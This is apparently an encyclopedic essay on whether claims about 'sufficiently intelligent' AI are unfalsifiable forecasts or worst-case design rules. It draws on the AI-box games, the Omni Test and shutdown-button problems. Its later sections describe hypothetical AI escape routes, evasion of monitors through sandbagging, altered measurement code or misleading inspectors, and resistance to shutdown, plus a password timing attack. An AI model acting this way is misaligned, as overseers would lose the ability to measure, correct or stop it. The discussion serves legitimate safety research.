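# Claims About Sufficiently Intelligent AI, Defended as Worst-Case Design Rules Instead of Predictions

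## What threshold claims say and why they are called unfalsifiable

In debates about the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), people often claim that a sufficiently intelligent system would escape from any sealed computer. They are responding to a proposal to run the AI on hardware whose only link to the outside world is a text channel to its programmers, and to keep it there until the programmers believe it is safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, presented the dispute in 2002 as a conversation between two people. One proposes the sealed hardware. The other replies that this might hold an AI less intelligent than a human, but that a mind which "thinks both faster and better than a human" could probably take over its keeper's mind through text alone. The proposer cannot imagine any words with that effect and objects, "I can always just say no."

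Yudkowsky offered to test the matter by role-play. He would play the AI and the doubter would play the gatekeeper, in a private chat lasting at least two hours. The gatekeeper could resolve beforehand to believe anything, and would collect $10 ($20 in the second game) for keeping the AI in. Neither player would reveal what they had said. Yudkowsky reports in *Shut up and do the impossible!* that the first gatekeeper let him out. He went on to play five such games, and Justin Corwin played 26 under looser rules. According to *AI Boxing*, an entry in the wiki of the discussion forum LessWrong, the gatekeepers released the AI in many of the games but not all.

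Yudkowsky himself calls his results "strictly anecdotal evidence". The sample is small and the transcripts are secret. Even a larger and more open series of games would not have settled the dispute, because the problem is the form of the claim.

### The logical form

A threshold claim is a claim that any system above some level of capability could or would do a certain thing. People who make such claims often write "sufficiently" instead of stating the level. They usually claim that the system could or would defeat a limit-dependent measure, which is a safety measure that works only while the system lacks some ability, knowledge, speed or access. For example, a sealed computer with a human at the text channel is safe only while the system can neither persuade the human nor find a flaw in the hardware. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would refute it.

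Write M for the safety measure and c(s) for the capability of a system s. The threshold claim then has this form:

> There is a level c* such that every system s with c(s) ≥ c* defeats M.

In this claim, reaching c* is sufficient for defeating M, so any system that reaches c* defeats M. It is not necessary, because weaker systems may also get out through luck or a careless guard. Yudkowsky's own success therefore fits the claim, since he is human and nobody had claimed that only a superhuman mind could talk its way past a gatekeeper.

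Suppose engineers seal a system of capability c0 in a computer, tell it to get out, and find that it stays in. They have learned that c*, if it exists, lies above c0. Anyone who holds the threshold claim can accept this result and answer that the system was not intelligent enough, and can give the same answer if a more capable system also fails to get out. To refute the claim, the engineers would have to show that for every level, however high, there is some system at or above it that M holds. No finite series of tests can show this, because c* may lie above the most capable system tested. The games that Yudkowsky and Corwin lost are therefore weak evidence against a claim about minds beyond the human level. If the laws of physics cap capability somewhere below c*, the claim is vacuously true, because no system ever meets its condition.

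Observation cannot prove the claim either. Yudkowsky's second gatekeeper knew that the first had let him out, and correctly remarked that this "doesn't constitute a proof". One escape at level c1 shows that one system got past one instance of M on one occasion. Another system of the same capability might fail, and so might a more capable one. To conclude that more capable systems would also defeat M, we must assume that added capability never makes defeating M harder. That assumption is plausible for most measures, but the escape does not establish it.

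A threshold claim can become falsifiable once somebody names the level. Take the claim that any system which outscores every human professional on a given set of persuasion tests will talk a given gatekeeper into releasing it within two hours. A single system that scores above that level, tries for two hours and isn't released would refute it. The time limit and the word "will" both matter. If the claim is only that such a system *could* get out, its defender may answer that the attempt would have worked on another day; the computer-security researcher Cormac Herley has a general proof about claims of this sort. The level also has to stay fixed. If a defender raises it after every failure, each failure refutes one version of the claim but not the bare claim that some such level exists.

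A worse problem arises when "sufficiently intelligent" is defined only by success. If it means "intelligent enough to defeat M", the threshold claim becomes the tautology that every system intelligent enough to defeat M is intelligent enough to defeat M. This is true however strong or weak M is, and it gives no reason to think that anyone will ever build such a system. Few people define the term this way openly. The claim tends to become circular after a test, when a system fails to defeat M and someone takes the failure as proof that it wasn't sufficiently intelligent. Avoiding this requires measuring capability before the test, by something other than the defeat of M.

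The expression c(s) ≥ c* assumes that a single number can rank all systems, but a chess program can beat every human player and be unable to hold a conversation. Yudkowsky's 2002 phrase, "both faster and better than a human", gives a rough level without specifying what the system must be better at. If persuasion, programming and knowledge of hardware each have their own scale, the threshold becomes a list of levels, one for each ability, and a system can be above some and below others. It then counts as a counterexample only if it meets every level on the list. That requirement is reasonable if the list is fixed before the test, but if the defender can add abilities afterward, it gives them another way to dismiss the result.

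### The charge of November 2025

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu made the charge of unfalsifiability at length in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (November 2025). The three are founders of Mechanize, a company whose long-term goal is to automate all valuable work. They were responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

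Their main target is a theory about what AI systems will want, which hardly involves containment. Developers train today's models by gradient descent, which adjusts the numbers inside a network step by step to improve its score on some objective. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with natural selection. It would have been hard to predict from how selection works that humans would enjoy ice cream, and they think nobody can predict from a training objective which preferences a mature AI will have. They expect those preferences to be alien to human ones, and they expect an AI with such preferences to kill everyone as a side effect once it has the power.

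Barnett and colleagues ask only that the predictions follow from a theory with evidential support, and that the theory have testable consequences for systems that already exist. They do not ask for an existing unfriendly superintelligence as evidence, which they say "would be unreasonable." If the theory has consequences only for future superintelligent AIs, they call it "functionally unfalsifiable". They also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares failed to foresee language models, or how easily developers would get such models to behave in a friendly manner, and then maintained each time that the new evidence had been compatible with their views all along.

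They illustrate the logical worry with a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies could be a plot to poison everybody, and one could even argue that most possible goals behind sharing cookies are not generous. But nobody takes the idea seriously without specific evidence of a plot. They think the idea that friendly chatbots have hidden motives should be treated the same way.

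There is some tension in their case. They write that the theory would "most naturally predict" AIs plotting to kill everyone, and that people rarely, if ever, catch AIs doing so. They also argue that the evidence in the book's online appendix favours the opposite theory. If evidence can count against the theory in this way, then it looks false rather than unfalsifiable. The two complaints are compatible only if the theory is vague, as they also charge, so that it seems to have consequences until somebody checks them.

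The book's division of history into a "before", when AI is too weak to resist correction, and an "after", when a superintelligence that tried to kill everyone would succeed, is the part that most resembles a threshold claim. Barnett and colleagues attack this division, but mostly on grounds other than unfalsifiability. They see a continuum between powerless agents and all-powerful ones. They place Microsoft in the middle, since it is hard to shut off but unable to conquer the world, and they expect engineers to have time to observe and correct faults in AIs that pass through this middle range. Their language is broad enough to cover claims about what a superintelligence could do only near the end, where they liken the book's method to theology and object to theories about "nonexistent, idealized, ultrapowerful beings".

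Their demand still applies to containment. Defenders of a threshold claim about sealed computers could meet it by drawing a consequence for weaker systems, for instance that systems with higher scores on independent tests of persuasion talk their way past gatekeepers more often. If the success rate were flat over a wide range of scores, that would count against the claim, even with c* still unstated.

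### Answers to the charge

A reader reposted Barnett and colleagues' essay on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2026. Yudkowsky joined the discussion there but did not address the essay's charge. He wrote only about money, after other readers had questioned his salary. He described a gift of cryptocurrency meant to leave him free to change his mind in public, and recalled two times he had changed MIRI's mission.

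Yudkowsky had already given a general answer in March 2024, before the essay existed. His *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology* imagines a spokesperson for a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays early investors with the money of later ones. The spokesperson promises that the next investors will get back 144% in two years, as all the previous ones did. A critic expects the scheme to collapse but can't say when, and the spokesperson calls the critic's view unfalsifiable. In Yudkowsky's simplest counterexample, the next flip of a coin has a 50% chance of refuting the hypothesis that the coin always lands heads, and no chance of refuting the hypothesis that it is fair. This is no reason to think that coins in the street always land heads. He concludes that being easy to refute is convenient in a belief, but only one virtue among several.

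This correctly shows that an unfalsifiable claim need not be false, but it gives no reason to believe one. Evidence about the coin also accumulates, which may not be true for threshold claims. One flip cannot refute fairness, but twenty heads in a row would have a probability of about one in a million if the coin were fair. The equivalent for a threshold claim is a series of tests at rising levels of capability, and how much the results should change a believer's confidence depends on where they expected the threshold to be. Suppose somebody thinks it 50% likely that c* exists, and spreads that 50% evenly over five levels. Assume for simplicity that M never fails below the threshold. If M then holds at the three lowest levels, 30 percentage points are ruled out. The threshold claim has 20 of the remaining 70, so its probability falls from 50% to about 29%. If the person had put the whole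 50% on the two highest levels, the same results would have left the probability at 50%.

Some defenders of the book reason as if they were in that last position. In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a line-by-line reply, S.K. argued that no known model could yet live independently of humans or take over, so the absence of attempts is not evidence of good motives. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that there are good reasons to expect the dangerous behaviour only in very capable systems, and that a logical argument can be sound before anyone has data. Either may be correct, but both concede Barnett and colleagues' complaint that the decisive observations come late.

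Yudkowsky and Soares maintain that there is already evidence for their theory. On a page of the book's online supplement, *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, they list cases of AIs misbehaving, including models that cheat on coding tasks and models that flatter their users, and write that these look just like what their theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and colleagues answer that such conduct is distinctly human, while S.K. points to models with an unexplained fixation on spirals. Because the two sides didn't agree beforehand on which behaviour would count as alien, the list does little to decide between the theories. A review in Lawfare made a milder criticism, since a thesis can be unproven and still be testable. It concluded that the book's central thesis "remains unproven" because it depends on open questions such as how hard alignment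 is and whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

In an older exchange on LessWrong, Hickey, who wrote *The unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence*, complained that Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom list separate routes to extinction, so that anyone who blocks one meets another. Richard Kennaway replied that an aeroplane can also fail in many ways, and that an engineer who prevents one fatal defect has to look for the next. He asked whether that makes safety engineering an unfalsifiable theory. The engineer in this comparison only has to decide what the aeroplane's safety can be allowed to depend on, which doesn't require predicting a crash.

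Defenders reply that threshold claims are design rules rather than forecasts. On this reading, designers should not let safety depend on a measure that works only below the limit c*, since nobody knows where c* lies. Does this restatement escape the charge of unfalsifiability, or does the charge now apply to another premise, such as the premise that a system might pass the limit?

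## The reply: a rule for designers instead of a forecast

Yudkowsky gave this reply in a conversation he describes in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017). He was looking for a way to track how quickly an AI system was improving, so that if it had a breakthrough during an overnight run, it would not keep thinking for long with nobody watching. The other person doubted that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities as broad as a human's, would gain power that fast. Yudkowsky recalls answering, roughly, "It shouldn't be your job to guess how fast the AGI might improve!"

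He argued that if a program will hurt people at some speed of improvement, its programmers have written the wrong program, whatever the true speed turns out to be. He did not argue that fast improvement was likely. He proposed that the system measure its own improvement and, if it improves by more than some amount X, suspend itself until a programmer has checked what happened. If the system worked as intended, this would protect people whether the gain took a millisecond or a month.

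Claims about sealed computers can be restated in the same way, as advice not to rely on a safety measure that works only below some level c*. Designers can follow this rule without believing that any system will ever reach c*, or even that c* exists, as long as they can't rule out that it does. Advice is neither true nor false, so no observation could refute the rule itself, but the reasons for following it include claims about the world.

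### The Omni Test

Yudkowsky's most general version of the rule is the Omni Test, described in *Omnipotence test for AI safety* on Arbital, a former website for explaining technical subjects. To apply the test, designers suppose their AI suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome it chooses. The AI passes if it would still be harmless, or would at least fail safely, for example by stopping to ask its users what to do. If designers can foresee that it might act destructively, they should treat this as a bug. The test is meant for agents that act in the real world, so a chess program doesn't have to pass it.

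Designers suppose that the machine is omnipotent so that no design can pass by relying on a limit to the machine's abilities. Nobody expects to build such a machine. Whether designers should design for omnipotence or for some lower level of capability is a separate question.

The test is also meant to expose bad aims. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle*, labelled a "proposed design rule", describes an AI as searching possible strategies for one that achieves its goal. If an AI in a sealed computer could achieve its goal better on the Internet, it will search for ways to get there, and its designers are hoping that it finds none. To be confident of that, they must have thought of every kind of strategy the AI will consider. Yudkowsky mentions that it could produce mobile-phone signals by controlling the pattern of its memory accesses, but adds that this trick would no longer be a surprise,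 since a human has already written it down. He would prefer a program that never runs the search.

### The argument in four premises

Yudkowsky doesn't state his reasoning as a formal argument, but we can reconstruct it from these texts. A load-bearing premise is an assumption that, if false, would defeat the whole argument that a system is safe. The first line of defence is the measure that safety is meant to depend on, and a fallback is a measure that designers keep in case it fails.

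1. Designers cannot be confident of an upper bound on what a future system will know or be able to do, or on how fast it will gain abilities.
2. A limit-dependent measure makes the safety of a design rest on such a bound.
3. Designers can usually find a design whose safety does not rest on one.
4. If a design would fail in some extreme case, it has a more general flaw, which may also cause failures in ordinary cases.

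The conclusion is that no such bound should be a load-bearing premise of the first line of defence.

Premises 1 and 2 show only that the case for safety contains a doubtful assumption. Almost every such case does, so the argument gives designers advice only if premise 3 is true and they have a better option. Premise 4 is for designers who reject premise 1. Even if they are certain that a limit will hold, Yudkowsky would want them to fix the design, because he takes the fact that it would fail beyond the limit as evidence of a flaw.

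The argument also depends on failure being very bad. In Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, Yudkowsky accepts that the makers of an ordinary word processor might wait for a customer to complain before they fix an exotic bug. A character in MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017) approves of fixing bugs as they appear when the software can't destroy anything important, and warns that robust systems take longer to build. Critics can therefore object that the rule relies on an unstated judgement about how bad failure would be.

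### Can designers bound a future system's abilities?

Yudkowsky's own wording of premise 1 is cautious. He writes that there are obstacles to becoming "extremely confident" of an upper bound on an advanced agent's power. A designer could be 95% sure a limit will hold and still fall well short of that standard.

The premise is much more plausible for some limits than for others. People can count the bits that a device sends down a cable, but they can't easily list the strategies of a mind that thinks better than they do, because they would have to think of the strategies themselves. Yudkowsky suggests that if anyone could securely contain a superintelligence, the setup would resemble a device that reports only whether mathematical statements are provable, and that can send out just 20 bits at controlled times. With 20 bits it could send one of about a million messages, which leaves much less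 room for persuasion than a conversation does. He still wouldn't trust the arrangement completely, since the hardware also gives off electromagnetic waves and the designers might have missed some other channel. They can measure the channels they know about more easily than they can rule out others.

In the comments on the Omni Test at Arbital, a critic whom another reader calls Paul objected to premise 1 in a related case. He asked whether an AI made of many interacting subsystems had to remain safe even if one subsystem alone became omniscient. He thought this would be nice to have but ambitious. He didn't expect large differences in power to arise unnoticed, and thought designers could say fairly precisely how large a difference would be safe. Another commenter replied that the AI should detect when one subsystem gets too far ahead, then limit that subsystem or suspend itself, and asked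 what would make the AI safe in the case Paul described. A third reader pointed out that Paul had called the case unlikely and had never said the AI would be safe in it.

As in the overnight conversation, one side offers a probability and the other asks for a mechanism. But Paul claimed to know the safe range, and the person in the overnight conversation apparently made no such claim. If designers can state such a range and check that the system stays inside it, premise 1 is false for that quantity, and the rule gives them less reason to redesign.

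Yudkowsky's texts also go beyond premise 1. He writes on Arbital that security against a superintelligence is "unobtainable" for human designers. He also thinks it extremely likely that any mind well beyond the human level could "hack" the people who read its messages. Both are ordinary threshold claims, offered as forecasts. The argument for the design rule doesn't depend on them, because it requires only that designers can't be confident they are false. Restating threshold claims as design rules therefore defends only part of what he wrote.

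### When safety rests on a bound

A design can include a measure that depends on a limit without resting its safety on that measure, so Premise 2 isn't true by definition, although it looks that way. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, a 2025 essay, predicts that no single brilliant idea will make AI safe. It recommends defence in depth (the "Swiss cheese" approach), in which designers stack several imperfect layers and rely on their flaws being in different places. Each layer may depend on some limit, but the failure of one limit needn't be fatal.

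How well layered safeguards work depends on whether the layers fail independently. Suppose a design has three layers, each with an independent 10% chance of failing. The chance that all three fail is then one in a thousand. But if there is also a 5% chance that the system becomes capable enough to defeat all three, the total risk is at least 5%, and more layers of the same kind will barely reduce it.

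Yudkowsky makes this argument with an example from cryptography. In the dialogue published by MIRI, Coral, a computer-security professional who speaks for him, imagines an amateur who invents twenty codes, applies them one after another, and reasons that an attacker surely won't be able to break them all. Coral expects an intern at the US National Security Agency to break the whole stack in an afternoon, because someone who can break one amateur code can probably break the rest. Premise 2 holds for a layered design if a single gain in ability would defeat every layer. The premise is much weaker if the layers depend on unrelated limits, for example if one relies on the system's limited knowledge of its hardware and another relies on a person never reading its output.

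### A better design for passwords

The best evidence for premise 3 comes from the way computers check passwords. An attacker might read the file where a computer stores its users' passwords, so Amber, the other character in the dialogue, suggests encrypting it. Coral answers that the computer must decrypt the file to check a password, so it must also store the key, which an attacker may steal too. Amber would hide the key elsewhere on the disk, and Coral asks whether seven keys in seven places would be better still. They would add little, because an attacker who has found the encrypted file and the first key has probably found a way to read the disk directly, and can get the other keys the same way.

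Coral's solution is to store a one-way hash of the password instead of the password itself. The hash is the output of a function that is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. When a user types in a password, the computer hashes it and compares the result with the stored hash. An attacker who steals the file gets only hashes, which the computer won't accept as passwords, so the programmer no longer has to assume that nobody can read the file.

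Programmers also attach a random string, called a salt, to each password before hashing it. Without salts, an attacker could work out the hashes of common passwords in advance and look for matches. Coral would still protect the file in case somebody has secretly broken the hash function.

This design is plainly better than hiding keys, but it depends on limits. Near the end of the dialogue, Coral proposes that programmers write down the factual assumptions behind their belief that a system is secure. Coral's examples are that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy and that no attacker can make more than a trillion guesses. Fifty bits means about 1.1 quadrillion equally likely passwords, so a trillion guesses would find a given one less than one time in a thousand. Coral then breaks the trillion-guess limit into simpler assumptions: the system accepts one attempt per second on each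 connection, and the attacker uses fewer than 300,000 connections for less than a month. Together, these allow up to roughly 800 billion guesses.

An attacker who has stolen the hashes can bypass the login page and test guesses as fast as their own hardware allows. At a billion guesses per second, checking every 50-bit password against one stolen hash would take about 13 days. An omniscient attacker would know the password without guessing, so the standard illustration of the rule fails the Omni Test.

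With the hash, the programmer no longer has to assume that nobody can read the file, which is hard to check because a bug anywhere in the system might make it false. In return, the programmer relies more heavily on the strength of the passwords, the amount of computation needed to guess them and the mathematics of the hash function. Experts have studied all of these, and programmers can add a margin of safety by requiring longer passwords. This fits abramdemski's summary of the security mindset in *Security Mindset* (2022), that the argument for a system's security should make as few assumptions as possible, each of them very certain, and should lead to a meaningful guarantee. The password example therefore supports a weaker version of premise 3, in which designers can often find a design that rests on limits they understand better.

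### The pause button and the system that pauses itself

Yudkowsky's example for AI starts with programmers who watch a system for unexpected gains in power and can press a pause button. The button protects people only if the programmers can notice a gain and press the button before the first serious harm. If they need ten minutes and the harm would come a month after the gain, they have plenty of time. If the harm would come a second after the gain, or if the programmers have gone home, the button is useless.

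The alternative is for the system to detect any gain in ability that nobody has approved, and to suspend itself until somebody approves it. If the system measures its abilities at fixed intervals, this greatly shortens the reaction time, but safety still depends on detecting the gain before it causes harm. Yudkowsky's other suggestion avoids this problem. The operators keep a list of methods that the system may use, and the system doesn't use a new method until they add it to the list. It then doesn't matter how suddenly an ability appears, because the system waits for approval and the operators don't have to intervene in time.

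The rule has other limits. Designers who choose an amount X must believe that gains smaller than X are harmless, even when several add up. They must also measure the abilities that matter. The programmer who inspects a suspended system must understand it well enough to know whether approval is safe.

Worse, a sufficiently capable system with the wrong aims could defeat the detector by performing badly on the measurements to hide what it can do, altering the code that takes them, or misleading the person who inspects it. If only the system's lack of skill prevents this, then self-suspension is also a limit-dependent measure. It may still be better than a button, but it would fail the Omni Test for the same reason.

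Yudkowsky's answer depends on the system's aims. Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* distinguishes three ways to keep an AI from doing harm with an Internet connection. Designers can direct the AI, so that it understands what is good and uses the connection well. They can limit it, so that it leaves the connection alone because nobody has approved that domain. They can also oppose it, by cutting the connection and hoping that an AI that wants one can't get it. Yudkowsky accepts direction and limitation as first lines of defence, and opposition only as a fallback.

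Self-suspension counts as limitation only if the AI isn't looking for a way around it; otherwise the same code amounts to opposition. An engineer therefore can't tell from the detector alone whether the design depends on a limit. That depends on whether the designers have built a system that leaves the detector alone however capable it becomes. This requires less than full direction, since the system doesn't have to know what is good in every situation. But it still requires the system to have certain aims, which the detector doesn't provide.

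When Yudkowsky wrote about this rule on Arbital, nobody knew how to meet it, and he called its implementation "a major open problem". He describes what goes wrong when programmers try to make an AI accept a shutdown button. An AI whose task is to fetch coffee, for example, can't do so once somebody has switched it off. If the programmers make it value the existence of the button, it has a reason to stop people from pressing it. If they make it want the button pressed whenever humans want that, it has a reason to influence what humans want. If they make it value its own shutdown after a press, it may build a second agent to fetch the coffee. They could try to build an AI that never thinks about the button, but a system that is good at forming an accurate picture of the world will tend to discover it.

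That is hard to reconcile with the claim that a better design is usually available. He is more careful in the 2017 dialogue, where he writes that designers needn't build in an assumption about speed "if you can find a design that's safe regardless". Somebody had already found such a design for passwords, but premise 3 was only a hope that future research would find one for advanced AI. If it doesn't, designers can't use the argument to decide which system to build. Yudkowsky would probably advise them not to build one at all. He writes on Arbital that if you asked a security professional for an operating system that would stay unhackable for a century, with the fate of the world depending on it, the correct response would be to ask you not to let the fate of the world depend on that.

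### Do extreme failures reveal general flaws?

Yudkowsky supports premise 4 with an imagined case at NASA. Engineers discover that their code will crash and a rocket's engines will explode if four planets line up, which won't happen for a hundred years. He thinks the engineers would still call this a major bug, because correctly designed software would never blow up the rocket. The bug shows that the code mishandles some general kind of case, of which planetary alignment may be only one example.

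A real case in the dialogue published by MIRI gives this some support. Companies used to send automatic emails from made-up addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they didn't own. They must have assumed that any replies went nowhere. Then somebody registered the domain and began to receive the replies, including messages with bank details and information about military bases in Iraq. A company could have avoided this by working out exactly what replies might contain, but it could also have used an address it controlled without working that out.

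But extreme failures don't always reveal a flaw. An engineer who rates a bridge for 40 tonnes knows that it would collapse under 4,000, and nobody treats that as a defect. The crash at NASA and the replies to donotreply.com were informative because they contradicted what people believed about their own systems. If designers have said openly that a measure works only up to some limit, they learn nothing new when it fails beyond that limit.

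Yudkowsky offers the further reason that the case of AI requires. He infers that an AI that would hurt people once it became omnipotent already prefers outcomes that people find unacceptable, and may already be searching for ways to bring them about. On this view, the AI's aims are already flawed, and only its weakness hides the flaw. This is convincing for the AI in the sealed computer that keeps looking for a way out, but less convincing for an AI that means well and would do harm only through clumsiness with new powers, as many well-meaning people might. Yudkowsky concedes that a design may be unable to use unlimited power safely. He asks only that such a system notice that something strange has happened and suspend itself.

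### Three strengths of the rule

The texts contain weaker and stronger versions of the rule, and the four premises matter differently to each.

The weakest version of the rule requires designers to state the limits they rely on. Arbital's *Flag the load-bearing premises* describes how to do this. If a critic says that a plan will fail and its author answers that it will be fine because of Y and Z, the author should mark Y and Z as important claims that may need their own debate. Coral's exercise with the 50 bits and the trillion guesses does this for passwords. However, a plan with a long list of assumptions can look less likely to succeed than a rival plan whose author has listed none. The Arbital page warns about this and points out that the critic's prediction of failure has load-bearing premises too.

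This version depends on very little of the argument. Barnett and colleagues could accept it without giving up any of their views, since they expect engineers to have time to observe and correct faults as AI systems grow more powerful. They would only have to state that expectation as a premise of their case for safety.

The middle version forbids designers from making such limits their first line of defense. In *Niceness is the first line of defense* (2017), Yudkowsky argues that the first line should be an AI that does not want to hurt people. Sealed computers and the lack of an Internet connection should count "only as backstops". He advises designers to begin as if these measures didn't exist, so that they stay focused on what the AI will want. This version needs premise 3 because something other than these limits must be able to serve as the first line.

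The strongest version, used in the Omni Test, treats any reliance on a limit as a bug, even when the designers are sure that the limit will hold. Yudkowsky thinks that if an AI is searching for a way past a security measure, the designers have already seen a bug, however strongly they expect the search to fail. This version depends mostly on premise 4.

A pause button has a different role under each version of the rule. Under the weakest version, designers only have to state their assumptions, so they may use the button as their main protection if they write down that no harm will come faster than an operator can react. Under the middle version, they may use it only as a backup for a system already designed to be safe without it. Under the strongest version, a system that would do harm if the operator reacted too late is defective even if the operator always reacts in time. Someone who argues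 that designers should state their assumptions, and then rejects a design because it has one, has switched to a different version of the rule.

### Why limit-dependent fallbacks are still allowed

Even the strongest version of the rule allows sealed computers. On Arbital, Yudkowsky asks designers to reason in two stages. They first assume that every measure for containing a hostile AI will fail, and try to design an AI that stays harmless or fails safely whatever it learns or becomes able to do. Then they assume that they got the design wrong, and add measures that would prevent a total catastrophe as long as the AI has only "realistic amounts of power". One such measure is a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, around the hardware of an AI designed not to want any unapproved contact with the outside world.

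In the second stage, designers have to assume that the AI's power has some limits, because no fallback could contain an omnipotent AI with bad aims. A fallback that works only against weaker systems is still useful, since the AI that goes wrong may be one of them. Yudkowsky therefore considers it reasonable for designers planning fallbacks to estimate what an AI can actually do. He would also keep a big red lever in the computing centre to cut off the electricity, in case the AI fails to suspend itself when it should.

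He compares these measures with the concrete shell around a nuclear reactor. The shell is there in case the core melts down, but no operator would deliberately let that happen and rely on the shell to contain it. If an AI ever tried to escape, its designers should be astonished and look for the assumption that had failed.

An extra layer can also weaken a system. In 1926 the makers of the German Enigma cipher machine added a reflector, which sent each letter back through the machine's wheels for another series of substitutions. This made the cipher more complicated, but it also meant that a letter could never be encoded as itself, which codebreakers relied on heavily. So Coral approves of extra layers only if they don't make the whole system harder to understand or give an attacker more to exploit. A Faraday cage easily meets this condition because it adds nothing to the AI's code, but a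 second AI that watches the first might not.

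## Assuming great ability and assuming hostility

Some threshold claims are about ability, such as "A sufficiently intelligent AI could talk its way out of a sealed computer." Others are about motive, such as "A sufficiently intelligent AI would try to get out." An AI might be able to leave but have no reason to, so people who argue that sealed computers are unsafe usually need both claims.

Take a safety measure M. Let A be the event that the system is able to defeat M, and W the event that it does so and causes harm. Then

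> P(harm) = P(A) × P(W | A),

where P(W | A) is the probability that a system able to defeat M would go on to do harm. If engineers put P(A) at 10% and P(W | A) at 5%, they estimate the risk at 0.5%. An engineer who follows the design rule discards the 10%, since nobody can be confident of it, and sets P(A) to 1. The risk is then 5%, and the way to reduce it is to give the system better aims. The engineer hasn't predicted that the system will have the ability, just as someone who designs a bridge for a full load of lorries hasn't predicted that the lorries will come.

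Claims about ability therefore convert easily into design rules. "It could defeat M" becomes "don't rely on it being unable to defeat M". Converting a claim about motive the same way gives "don't rely on it being unwilling to defeat M", which contradicts Yudkowsky's own advice that the first line of defence should be an AI that does not want to hurt people.

### The exchange on optimisers and malice

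A commenter on Arbital's page *AI safety mindset* raised a closely related objection. The page compares AI safety with computer security, but notes that they differ because an AI shouldn't be an adversary "if everything goes right". The commenter complained that Yudkowsky often applies the security mindset where no intelligent adversary exists yet, to argue that some design might create one.

The commenter thought it "pretty defensible" to assume that a system built to maximise something might do so extremely well, but "considerably more speculative" to assume that developers may get a malicious superintelligence whenever they use gradient descent to do something impressive. The commenter found no defence of the second assumption on the page, and didn't want arguments about it to distract people from the more modest one.

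Assuming great ability, without hostility, is enough to rule out some designs. AIXI, a mathematical design for a general agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, acts to maximise a reward signal, which Hutter imagined its creators would control. According to Arbital, Hutter's student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI would get more reward by seizing control of the signal and making sure its creators never regained it. AIXI needn't be malicious or faulty to do this. Its definition includes its goal, so we can predict its behaviour once we assume what it is able to do.

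We can't do this for a network trained by gradient descent. Its developers know which score they trained it to improve, but they don't know what the finished network is pursuing, or whether it is pursuing anything. To get from what the network could do to what it would do, they need another premise about what training produces.

Yudkowsky took that premise from evolution. He replied that if you run hill climbing (a search that keeps whatever changes improve the score) with enough computing power and select programs for their effects on the world, you will get a superintelligence whose aims differ from the ones you selected for. "That's where humans come from in the first place," he wrote. Soares makes the same comparison in *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, a 2017 talk at Google, noting that natural selection optimised brains strictly for genetic fitness and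 people use birth control anyway.

The human case shows that selecting for one thing can produce a mind that wants another, but it is a single case, and humans are not superintelligences. Having aims that differ from the selection criterion is also not malice, just as people who use birth control are not hostile to their genes. The human case would be enough to support a rule that designers should not assume training gives a system the aims they intended. But Yudkowsky's reply was a forecast, which one example supports much less well.

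In a reply, the commenter separated two worries. The first is that developers may optimise a system for X and be unhappy when they get X, as Hutter's imagined creators would be. The second is that they may optimise for X and get a system that pursues something else, Y. The commenter expected most serious people to accept that the second is a problem, and perhaps even that it happens generically, but doubted that they would see it as similar to defending a computer against an attacker.

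Yudkowsky argued that when developers build an AI to optimise for X, they have to foresee which option will score highest, so they are pitting their own search ability against the AI's. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber once suggested that an AI motivated to improve its compression of sensory data would do science and create art. Arbital argues that the AI would score much better by building devices that encrypt long streams of zeros and later reveal the key. An encrypted stream looks random and can't be compressed, but with the key the AI can reduce it to almost nothing. If the developers then forbid encryption, the AI will turn to the best trick they haven't forbidden.

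Yudkowsky compared this problem to cryptography because an advanced system that pursues a goal Y may pretend to pursue the intended goal X. Developers who have corrected every difference they noticed between X and Y are like programmers who have closed every security hole they know about. They don't know what differences remain, so they need to write down why they think the gap is small and let other people attack the reasoning.

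His answer supports assuming great ability better than it supports assuming hostility. The case for assuming great ability needs only a stated objective and a strong search. For hostility, the comparison with an attacker holds only if the system already has aims to hide, and the commenter had asked for a defence of that kind of assumption.

### Search without an enemy

Yudkowsky also answers that a strong search can be dangerous even if nothing hostile is doing the searching. Coral, the security professional in the dialogue published by MIRI, gives the example of a program that accepts one kilobyte of input. That is 8,000 bits, so there are 2^8000 possible inputs, or about 10^2400. Suppose 10^100 of them make the program misbehave. Then only one input in 10^2300 is bad. The universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. Testing a billion random inputs per second would take about 10^2291 seconds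 to find a bad one, but somebody who understands the program might find one in an afternoon.

Amber, the other character, concludes that the programmer faces an adversary who may be more intelligent. Coral calls this almost right, but says that what matters "isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part", since anything that selects strongly for unusual states endangers the program.

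The calculation leaves out how a directed search finds its target. Arbital gives the example of a machine that guards a 20-character password. Its builder has proved that it answers only "Yep" or "Nope", but it checks a guess one character at a time and stops at the first mistake, so it takes slightly longer to reject a guess that begins correctly. If the password consists of lower-case letters, there are about 2 × 10^28 possibilities, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about 600 billion years. An attacker who times the rejections can find the letters one by one, with at most 26 candidates for each of 20 positions, or 520 in all. Even if the attacker has to test each candidate a million times to average out random delays, the total is 520 million guesses, which would take about half a second at the same speed.

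The attacker succeeds because each rejection leaks a little information. If the machine took the same time over every wrong guess, and leaked nothing in any other way, a brilliant attacker would do no better than a stupid one. Search also can't find a flaw that doesn't exist. Coral remarks that if a system has no way of misbehaving, it doesn't matter whether the defender has an IQ of 140 and the attacker 160. So a strong search is dangerous only if the system has a flaw and the search gets some guidance towards it. Designers can work on either condition to make the system safer without guessing how strong the search will be.

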